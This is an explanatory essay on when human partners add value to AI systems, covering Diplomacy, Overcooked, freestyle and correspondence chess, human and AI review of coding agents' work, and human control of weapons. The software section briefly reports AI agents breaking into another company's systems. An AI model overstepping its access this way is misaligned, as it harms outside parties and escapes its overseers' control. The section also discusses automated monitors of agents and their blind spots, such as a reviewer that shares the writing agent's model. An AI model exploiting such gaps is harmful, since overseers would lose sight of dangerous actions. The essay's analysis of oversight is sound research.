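Cicero, which Meta entered in an online league in 2022, also had to negotiate. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that it used the same kind of penalty to predict the other players' moves from the board and their messages, and then picked a plan. A language model trained on messages from 40,408 human games wrote messages based on the plan. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or revealed too much.

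In 40 games against 82 people, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, while its opponents' was 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played five or more. Each round of negotiation lasted five minutes. Nobody told the players that they were facing an AI, so the result doesn't show how people would treat an ally they knew was one.

Experts rated 37% of the planned messages as high quality, compared with 21% of those from a language model that had neither the plan nor the state of the board, so pure imitation would not have been enough.

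The first premise of the competition argument, that tying an AI to human behavior lowers its performance, is false for these agents when they play with people. The agents scored better with the human data, so nobody had to require the researchers to keep it.

### Overcooked: practising with a model of a person

Diplomacy mixes cooperation with competition. Carroll and colleagues wanted a purely cooperative test, so they built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it on a dish. Both receive the same reward.

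For each of five kitchens, the team recorded about 16 games between pairs of people and trained two imitators on separate parts of the recordings. One imitator was the practice partner for an agent that learned by trial and error, and the other stood in for a human in tests. Agents trained by self-play or in a population of other agents scored very well with partners of their own kind but far worse with the stand-in. The agent that practised with an imitator did much better with the stand-in than these agents did, and a plain imitator generally scored in between.

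Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent that had practised with a human model scored higher than both alternatives in three kitchens and about the same as the better alternative in the other two. In some kitchens, teams of a person and this agent also outscored pairs of humans.

The advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the self-play agents' habits and adapted to them. In a ring-shaped kitchen, those agents usually stuck to one direction of travel and kept bumping into the human player until the human gave way. The agent trained with a human model often took whichever route the person left free.

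### Cooperation without human recordings

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that an agent might recover most of the lost performance without human data if it practised in a wide enough range of situations. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, showed that this was possible in Overcooked. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved each one at three stages: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all the saved versions. Because these partners no longer changed, the new agent had to adapt to them.

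In games with 114 people, this agent delivered more soup than one trained with a model of human play, and the participants preferred it. Practising with clumsy early versions of its partners, as well as fully trained ones, raised its score with a simulated human from 4.7 to 10.6 deliveries per game.

A later paper, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), describes an agent that practised with partners following different conventions. In one kitchen, 25 people scored higher on average with this agent than with an expert human partner. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues varied the kitchens as well as the partners. Seventy-three people played with their agent in two kitchens it had not trained in. They scored higher with it than with five rival agents, most of which had trained in those kitchens.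 However, none of the six agents had learned from human recordings, so the experiment doesn't compare the new method with the best use of human data.

Researchers can also give simulated partners human limits without recording anyone's play. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft with partners that reacted 140 to 190 milliseconds late and missed small changes in speed and tilt. The researchers took these limits from research on human perception and movement. The agents matched the strongest alternatives when paired with simulated partners, but the team has not tested them with people yet.

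In Overcooked, imitation is one way to make an agent suit people, and a developer who finds a cheaper way can abandon it. Doing without imitation works partly because everyone agrees on what counts as success. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example where they don't. A person who dislikes onions starts making tomato soup, but an agent trained by Strouse's method adds onions anyway, and the mixed soup is worthless. The paper proposes adding practice partners with human preferences, even preferences that lower the score. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that any method without human data has the same weakness if the reward fits poorly with how people approach the task.

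Language is even harder to replace, because there is no reason to expect an agent that invents its own signals to end up with English, no matter how varied its practice partners are.

### When the AI is far more able than its partner

In most of these experiments, the partners were fairly close in ability, sometimes by design. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), a study with 119 people, slowed its agents to the speed of an average human player. It isn't clear that fitting in with people would still be an advantage if the AI were vastly better at the task.

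Chess offers some evidence that a program can win by adapting to a weaker partner. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) paired very strong programs with much weaker ones in team versions of the game. Programs designed to allow for a weak partner beat an AlphaZero-type engine that was stronger at ordinary chess. The weak partners were also chess engines, so the result shows the value of adapting to lower skill, not of resembling a person.

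A large gap in ability also gives the buyer the option of replacing the person with a second AI agent, and a buyer who cared only about output would do so. Pairs of Carroll's self-play agents scored higher than pairs that included a simulated human, even when that human's partner had been trained on it. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that in Overcooked games with 40 people, human–AI pairs also generally scored lower than pairs of AI agents.

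*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, cites a meta-analysis with similar results across many tasks. On average, people did better with AI help than without it, but the combination did no better than the stronger of the two alone. Once the AI is the stronger one, its skill at working with people is worth paying for only if a person has to take part anyway, perhaps as the patient, the customer or the official who must sign.

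### When most of the players are machines

The Diplomacy results also suggest that knowledge of human play could become less useful as AI systems come to deal mainly with one another. SearchBot's knowledge of human play helped it among human-like players but was nearly useless among six DORAs.

In a simple model, a share q of an agent's partners follow the human convention, the rest follow a single machine convention, and a deal succeeds only if both sides follow the same one. The human convention is the better choice for the agent if q is above one half. If deals under the machine convention are worth twice as much, q has to be above two thirds.

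Machines may not agree on a single convention, though, just as the two DORAs didn't. If the other partners are split equally among four machine conventions, and all deals are worth the same, the human convention is the best choice whenever q is above one fifth. Human language and habits could therefore remain the common standard between AI systems from different companies for some time after people become a minority of the participants, because every developer has data on them. A company whose agents deal only with each other can train them together, so it doesn't have this reason to keep the human convention.

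## Chess: how long a human partner helped the machine

In Diplomacy and Overcooked, the agents had to deal with people because people were playing. A chess program, or engine, can play without a human partner, so adding one is worthwhile only if the pair plays better than the engine alone. Chess players have been testing such pairs since 1998.

### From León to the amateurs of 2005

A year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov tried "advanced chess", in which each player uses a computer during the game, in León, Spain. He had previously beaten his opponent, Veselin Topalov, 4–0 without computers. According to the timeline in *Chess AI Implications Other Fields*, this match ended 3–3 because the computers cancelled out Kasparov's advantage in calculating tactics.

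In 2005 the German company ChessBase hosted a "freestyle" tournament on its online server, which anyone could enter with any help they liked. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) called it a shock when the Hydra machines, which ran on 16 and 32 processors with special chess hardware, went out early. The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with ratings of 1685 and 1381 (grandmasters are usually above 2500). Using three ordinary home computers, they beat grandmasters who also had chess engines.

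Stephen and Cramton (2005) describe their method in *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*. They usually narrowed a position down to three possible moves or fewer, based on their own experience or on which moves the engines agreed on. Each of them then explored different lines, and they compared evaluations from two engines, Shredder and Fritz. They had learned which kinds of position each engine got wrong. They also knew that an engine searches a limited number of moves ahead and misses whatever lies just beyond, which is called the horizon effect.

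Preparation mattered as much. In one game of the final, which they won against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, they chose an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of games between engines, and used an idea he had found in an old correspondence game. Later they rejected the move that almost every engine ranked first, because they thought another move would drive Dobrov's queen to a worse square.

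Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process could beat a strong computer alone. One tournament is weak evidence for a general rule. The amateurs' method also depended on engines having faults that a patient person could learn.

### Did people start losing games in 2007?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern writes that from about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The human partner's role, he writes, shrank to preparing openings.

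The tournament of June 2007 gives his date mixed support. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who played in it, reported on both stages. The qualifier had 112 entrants and allowed each player an hour per game, plus 15 seconds a move. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that about half the entrants let their engines play automatically. An engine called Mission Control, running alone on 32 processors, came first, and five of the ten qualifiers were engine-only. Engines alone qualified about as often as engines with human partners, although differences in hardware make this a rough comparison.

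People did better in the final. Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that human–engine teams took the first four places and Mission Control came sixth. In the first round, a team led Mission Control into a fashionable opening and then played a fairly new move that its stored openings didn't cover. The engine kept playing quickly when it needed more time to calculate. It didn't search far enough ahead to find the sacrifice that justified the team's attack, and it resigned on move 26. But the fourth-place player intervened in only two of his nine games and otherwise relied on the engine and a strong set of prepared openings.

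So 2007 looks slightly early for the best teams, at least when they knew their opponents and had time to prepare. *What are humans still good for?* (2013), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution that draws on a discussion among computer-chess enthusiasts, reports that the best teams still beat engines around 2008 in ninety-minute games, but perhaps no longer did by 2013. People had stopped helping long before that in games of a minute or less, but they still helped in games with a day per move. People need time to improve on an engine's choice, and they needed more of it as engines got better.

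In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used Stockfish 4, a 2013 engine, to judge the moves in 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 and in a similar number by engines alone from the same years. Freestyle teams had 85 of the 100 best scores for choosing the same move as Stockfish, but their average error was slightly larger than the engines'. Many of the engine games were slower than the freestyle games, though, so the larger average error doesn't show that people were making the engines worse.

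The 2013 post also lists what the human partners did. They steered the engine's search, managed its clock, set traps in the opening and looked for positions where two engines disagreed. The post predicted that this last job would survive the longest, although people would have to look deeper and deeper to find serious disagreements. By 2024 a program was doing that job. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) describes a system in which software chooses between engines of different types.

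### Correspondence chess today

If a person can still add something to a chess engine's play, it should show in correspondence chess. Players may think about a move for days, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines.

The human partner's help hardly shows in the results of the world correspondence championship. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship, in the 1960s, with 12 more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won the 32nd, which ended in 2022, with two wins and 14 draws. *32nd ICCF WC statistics* counts 119 draws in the 136 games of that final. One player lost 13 of the other 17, apparently by forfeiting most of them. Of the 120 games that didn't involve him, 4 had a winner, and The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) counts only one of those as an ordinary win. One of Edwards's wins was against the player who lost 13 games, and the other came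 from an opponent's clerical error in entering a move.

The 33rd final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins. According to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025), all ten wins resulted from the death of a competitor, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov. Ten players shared the title.

Ratings seem to matter less too. ICCF results from one 2025 group show that six players, rated from 1938 to 2410, all drew with each other. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated 472 points higher than an opponent should score about 94% of the points.

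These draws leave open whether the human partners contribute anything. Chess between very strong players tends towards a draw, and the organisers of the main engine championship start games from unbalanced positions to avoid this. If both sides already play almost perfectly, even a useful human idea may not be enough to win. No engine plays alone in these finals, so the pairs can't be compared with one. The results do show that a better human partner no longer gets a noticeably better result. Most of the few wins came from human failings that an unattended engine wouldn't have had, which fits Gwern's remark about misclicks.

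Edwards believes he still adds something. He told Carter (2023), in *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, that he had played through all of his opponents' games and prepared new ideas for each opponent. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he says that he inspired and directed the long-term plans while computers checked them. He thinks engines are weak at long-range planning when the pawns are locked in place.

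Edwards gives an example in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. Against Sergey Osipov, he had a four-step plan to force one of Black's pawns down the board. The second step alone took about 40 moves. He thought he could force the third, but it needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried something else, and the game was still drawn. His earlier examples are wins, but they predate the latest engines, which use neural networks to judge positions. Edwards says that these engines have changed everything, and that long manoeuvres of this kind may be the main hope people have left.

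People remain in correspondence chess because the federation organises it for people and awards its titles to them. In the freestyle tournaments, entrants competing for prize money could choose whether to let an engine play for them, and about half of the 2007 field already did. Even there, the organisers considered making everyone enter their moves by hand, because automatic play kept causing crashes and disconnections.

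### When a second opinion helps

A simple calculation shows why a partner can become a burden without getting any worse. Let a be the share of cases in which the machine is right. The person overrules a share o of its right answers, making them wrong, and repairs a share r of its wrong ones. The pair is then right in this share of cases:

a(1 − o) + (1 − a)r

The person improves the result only if they repair more answers than they spoil, that is, if (1 − a)r is greater than a × o.

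Suppose the machine is right 95% of the time, and the person overrules 4% of its right answers and repairs 20% of its wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, the person spoils 38 of the 950 right answers and repairs 10 of the 50 wrong ones. The pair gets 922 right, or 92.2%, which is worse than the machine alone. The person has some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since they are five times as likely to overrule a wrong one. But the machine gives 19 right answers for every wrong one, so the person has far more chances to spoil an answer than to repair one.

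The same person would have been useful to a weaker machine:

| Machine alone | Machine with this person | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 73.2% | +3.2 |
| 80% | 80.8% | +0.8 |
| 90% | 88.4% | −1.6 |
| 95% | 92.2% | −2.8 |
| 99% | 95.2% | −3.8 |

The human partner goes from helping to harming when the machine is right about 83% of the time. In practice this may happen at a lower accuracy, because a better machine's remaining mistakes are often harder to spot, which lowers r.

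A person can delay the change by intervening less. If they overruled only 0.5% of the right answers and still corrected 20% of the wrong ones, the pair would be right 95.5% of the time. The freestyle players did something like this when they intervened only in openings, where they had research that the engine lacked.

The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. In the 95% example, the person spoils 3.8 correct answers for each wrong one they fix. Including them is still worthwhile if the mistakes they catch would have done, on average, more than 3.8 times as much harm as the ones they introduce. This exception matters little in chess, but it might matter in a hospital or a bank.

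### Beyond chess

avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, summarises Gwern as predicting that no useful combination of person and machine would last more than ten years. Even in chess it seems to have lasted a little longer, since the best teams were still ahead around 2008, ten years after León. A commenter, norswap, objected to generalising from games in which the options are limited and both players see everything.

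Experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond chess, though not to every task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at a task but, as the calculation above suggests, to hurt when the AI was better.

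The type of task mattered too. In decision tasks, such as judging whether a review is fake, the combination lost 0.27 standard deviations. In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, it gained 0.19, but there were too few of these experiments to rule out no effect. This may be because a person making a decision has to accept or reject an answer, while a writer can keep the good parts of a draft and replace the rest.

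Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Half could use GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, as well as their usual references. Access to GPT-4 barely improved the doctors' diagnoses. Those who had it scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 by itself scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers had written its instructions carefully, so part of its lead over the doctors who used it may reflect how they phrased their questions.

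A second trial by many of the same researchers, published in 2025, had a better result for doctors working with GPT-4. It tested 92 doctors on decisions about treatment and care, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone, so the trial found no sign that adding a doctor improved on the model's own results.

Both trials used written cases, which leave out examining a patient and noticing what to ask. They also used a model that is now more than three years old. If newer models make fewer mistakes on such cases, doctors will have to be more selective about overruling them, and may need information outside the written record to improve on their answers.

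## Software development: human review of work written by AI

The doctors who used GPT-4 looked at one case at a time, but a programmer may now supervise several coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own), each of which can produce code faster than a person can read it. A software company therefore has to consider how many checks its staff can do, as well as whether each check improves the result.

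### Where a person approves

A new feature typically reaches users in five steps:

1. A person describes what they want, such as a button that exports a report.
2. The agent proposes a plan, which the person accepts or rejects.
3. The agent edits files and runs commands. In a cautious setup, it asks permission each time.
4. The agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change to the team's shared code. A colleague reviews it, and if it is acceptable the team merges it.
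5. Someone decides to release a new version.

In 2025 and 2026, coding tools and their users cut back on human approval of commands, and some companies cut back on human review of pull requests.

### Permission for each command

In early 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, still required users to approve each action by default, according to an Anthropic study reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Users could turn the approval prompts off. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports the study's finding that new users did so about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time.

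On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. In this mode, a separate AI classifier checks each action and blocks any that look destructive, irreversible or unauthorised. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post about the change, cites data Anthropic published with it. Users had approved 97% of command prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands through.

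Nearly all the commands may have been harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore tested reviewers by secretly replacing one routine prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. The classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the same situations. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session, but only 5% once they had answered more than 50 prompts.

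Anthropic, which sells the product, reported these figures itself. The testers also worked in isolated environments, where a bad command couldn't destroy anything of their own, so they may have been less careful than usual. A classifier that catches more dangerous commands is also less useful if it stops many harmless ones. But Anthropic's data from real use is consistent with these results. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for further review, 6.3% of those with manual approval had probably caused severe unintended harm, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

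A company could keep both checks, but the person would add little. If people and the classifier miss commands independently of each other, a person who catches 13.6% of the remaining 11% raises the total from 89% to about 90.5%. Once the person has answered 50 prompts, the gain falls to about half a percentage point, and the user still has to answer every prompt to get it. For most users the burden of the tie, c, was evidently greater than its value, v, and many had switched the prompts off before Anthropic changed the default.

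Users behaved differently when Claude Code showed them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Some may have changed their minds. But users can judge a plan against what they wanted from the software, which the agent has to guess, whereas few can tell at a glance what a long command will delete. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-risk changes to live systems.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic has argued against rules requiring approval of every action, because they would add friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic's test supports this for single commands, but the company also has a commercial interest in agents that don't stop to ask for approval.

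### Human review of pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests each of them merged per month within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

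AI probably doesn't account for the whole increase. The researchers estimated a gain of 1.46 times when they compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though the researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

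Review changed a great deal over the same period:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The company as a whole was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. By a rough calculation from these figures, the number of pull requests that received a person's written comments still rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month, so most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The company left much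 of the remaining work to AI reviewers.

This was mainly a response to delay. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments took more than about 63 hours to merge. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Waiting times for pull requests overall fell because humans carefully reviewed fewer of them, and some were approved automatically instead.

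He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and developers did not spend disproportionate time fixing bugs after merging AI-written code. Neither measure would reveal a security hole that nobody has noticed or code that will be hard to maintain in three years, and the researchers say they cannot rule out such costs. The target gave managers no reason to look for them, because it counted merged pull requests and gave no credit for review. If a missed bug exposes customers' data, much of the harm will fall on those customers, who had no say in how the company reviewed its code.

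The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests by a person working with AI received no outside review or comment. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which calculated a rate for each project so that the largest wouldn't dominate, found that the typical project merged almost nothing without review. Among projects that skipped reviews, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. These projects seem to have prioritized reviewing the changes that could do more damage.

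Even where people still review code, they may be reading it less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations with AI projects and found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines of code, including on code that showed no sign of AI use.

Studies differ on whether AI-written changes take longer to merge. At He's company, they took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, perhaps because developers gave the agents simpler tasks. Pull requests from four of the five agents still received more comments than people's did.

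### More code, but not as much more software

A merged pull request is useful only once it reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, the batches of edits that developers save, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. The increases at later stages were much smaller, at 50% for the number of projects and 30% for releases.

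LeadDev, a trade publication, reports that a 741% increase in lines of code led to 65% more pull requests. It puts the increase in releases at 20%, which is lower than the figure in the paper's abstract.

Amdahl's law, by which the steps that don't speed up limit the speed-up of the whole, can reproduce the gap. An increase of 180% means 2.8 times as much coding, and an increase of 30% means 1.3 times as many releases. Suppose coding originally made up 36% of the work behind a release, and everything else takes as long as before:

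1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3

On these assumptions, even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56%.

The calculation also gives an idea of what a company would gain by abolishing human review. Suppose review was a tenth of the original work, leaving 54% for all the other steps. Without review, the company could make 1.5 times as many releases as it originally did, about 15% more than a rival that kept its reviewers and made 1.3 times as many. When everything except review speeds up a hundredfold, the advantage can be twelvefold, but software companies are far from that point as long as people also have to decide what to build, test it with users and coordinate with other teams. Many companies might give up a 15% advantage to avoid a serious failure.

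The 36% figure is inferred rather than measured. An agent may save its work in smaller batches than a person would, in which case coding sped up by less than 2.8 times and made up a larger share of the original work. Companies that release on a fixed schedule may also put more into each version without releasing more often. Either would produce a gap between commits and releases even if human review caused no delay.

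Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, so when AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work, producers use only about 0.25% more of it relative to human work. At this elasticity, AI is a poor replacement for human work, and more AI makes people's time more valuable.

They also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had risen moderately but total usage hadn't. Faster review wouldn't increase usage there, because people have limited time to use apps.

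Review seems to be a tighter constraint in the AI laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase overstates the productivity gain, and names human code review as a new bottleneck. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead identifies the bottlenecks as computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate. Both companies' figures are self-reported.

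### What people still add

OpenAI also reports that over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. It concludes that agents still need significant steering, especially on complex tasks. The figure covers the six months before September 2026, and OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded. An intervention doesn't show that the agent would otherwise have failed, since a researcher may step in just to save a few minutes. Nearly half of these tasks may also have succeeded without any intervention.

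Anthropic's evidence on research decisions is more informative, though it too is self-reported. The company found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session turned out, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time when the suggestion came from Anthropic's best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time when it came from the best model of April 2026. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Asking Claude would therefore have helped researchers who could recognise their own wrong turns, but always following its suggestions would have meant throwing away many good decisions.

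In ordinary programming, too, people mostly decide what to do and leave the method to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject.

But the share of work that AI leads is growing quickly. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports figures that Anthropic published in September 2026, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (fully autonomous). Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of the work.

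Anthropic also said that Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area the company measured. This is weaker evidence of the value of people than it seems, because full autonomy (AL5) requires the AI to find a problem, solve it and deploy the solution with nobody involved. A company that requires a person to supervise the work will never record AL5, even if the supervisor adds nothing. Anthropic's finding shows only that it keeps people involved, whereas OpenAI's count of interventions at least shows people doing something.

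### AI reviewers, with people for the flagged cases

A company can have AI check all the work and pass only the doubtful cases to a person. How well this works depends on what the AI misses.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each with a bug that people had later confirmed and fixed. Counting only each reviewer's five most serious comments, the best one, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. The leading model five months earlier had found 47.7%. Scores dropped by up to 25.5% on a further 800 pull requests from a large company's private code, where finding the bugs more often required knowledge of the wider project.

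Yang and colleagues conclude that people still need to review code, because the agents miss more than 20% of the bugs that people found. Their test doesn't show whether people are better reviewers, though, since it contains only bugs that somebody eventually found and doesn't score human reviewers on the same tasks. The original review missed about half of the bugs, which were found only after the change had been merged. The best agent caught 64.2% of these. Anthropic similarly estimates that an AI review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs that got past its engineers and caused incidents on its website. The results favour using both kinds of reviewer, at least on code where a bug would do a lot of damage.

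Anthropic supervises its own agents in a similar way. According to Mint, about 30,000 of them were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automated monitor screens every action before it happens, and that month it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system examines their work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. OpenAI also extended its automated monitoring after the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into another company's systems.

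Nearly all the actions go ahead without a person's approval, so this isn't human in the loop in the strict sense. The people who read those 50 transcripts see an agent's actions only afterward. They can repair any damage and change the rules, but they can't block the action. If the system instead holds a flagged action until someone decides, a person is in the loop for that action only.

Meeting the strict definition doesn't guarantee useful oversight either. A reviewer who approves a pull request without reading it still counts as in the loop, as did the testers who let 86% of dangerous commands through. An engineer who reads only the week's 50 worst cases may prevent more harm, if the AI identifies those cases correctly.

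That condition is the weak point of the arrangement. If the AI reviewer classifies a dangerous change as harmless, no person sees it. The agent that wrote the change may have missed the same danger, especially if both run on the same model. One remedy is for people to also read a random sample of the unflagged changes. If they read 300 and find no serious bug, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged changes contain one they would recognise.

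Reviewers need to read the same number of changes whether the agents produce 10,000 a month or 100,000, so faster agents don't add to their work. This kind of check is much less useful against rare disasters, because reviewers would have to read about 30,000 changes to show in the same way that fewer than one in 10,000 is dangerous.

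## Weapons: keeping a person in the decision to fire

An army can't reverse a strike the way a software company can usually reverse a bad change, so checking a sample of attacks afterwards is a poor substitute for having a person decide beforehand. Enemies also benefit from even short delays, and they try to cut the connection between a weapon and the person in charge of it.

### Three arrangements

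Military writers usually distinguish three arrangements. The practical difference is what happens when the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | Usual name | If the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | Human in the loop | The weapon holds fire | A drone pilot who picks out a vehicle on a screen |
| A person can veto an attack | Human on the loop | The weapon fires | A ship's gun set to shoot down incoming missiles automatically |
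| No person is involved after launch | Human out of the loop | The weapon fires, and nobody can stop it | Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles until it detects a radar and dives on it |

Some weapons can work in more than one of these ways. The crew of a Patriot air-defence battery can approve each shot or switch the system to automatic.

The value of having a person approve or veto a shot depends on how much time they have to decide. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen, after the system classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. A British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

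### Reaction time and jamming

A sea-skimming missile stays below a ship's radar horizon until it is perhaps 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second it arrives 83 seconds later, and at 900 metres per second, 28 seconds later. If the crew needs 20 seconds to study the screen and approve a shot, it has about a minute left against the slower missile and 8 seconds against the faster one. If several missiles arrive together, the crew can't approve the shots one by one. Two drones flying towards each other, each at 40 metres per second, close a 400-metre gap in five seconds.

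In missile defence, the attacker determines how long a person has to approve firing, and approval after that is useless. This is why navies accepted automatic defensive guns decades ago. Slow human review is less serious at a software company, where it reduces output but doesn't stop it.

Even a pilot who decides quickly can't control a drone if the radio link fails. The small attack drones common in Ukraine send video to a pilot, who steers them by radio. A jammer drowns out these signals, and hills or buildings can block them as the drone descends towards its target. An army can replace the radio with something harder to jam, have the pilot choose the target before the link fails, or let the drone's software choose it.

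### What became autonomous in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine have tried all three. The most common form of autonomy is final guidance, which works like this:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area by radio.
2. The pilot finds a vehicle or position in the video and marks it.
3. Software on the drone tracks the marked object and steers towards it, even if the radio link fails.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, surveyed these systems in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). Software was taking over navigation without satellite signals, object recognition in video and the final approach to the target. People still chose the targets and decided whether to attack.

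Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%, cutting the number of drones a unit needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. She doesn't sell drones, but her figures don't come from a controlled trial with the same crews and targets, and other observers give higher success rates for ordinary drones. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the British defence institute RUSI, estimated in February 2025 that 20–40% of Ukraine's pilot-steered drones reached their targets. Jakub Jajcay, who served in a Ukrainian drone team, counted hits on 43% of its flights. The rate fell to 20–30% when he included requests the team had turned down because of weather, faults or jamming.

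If the starting rate was 30%, Bondar's upper figures would mean about a 2.5-fold improvement, compared with about fivefold from her own starting rate. Manufacturers of guidance modules also advertise increases of several times, but they have an incentive to report high figures.

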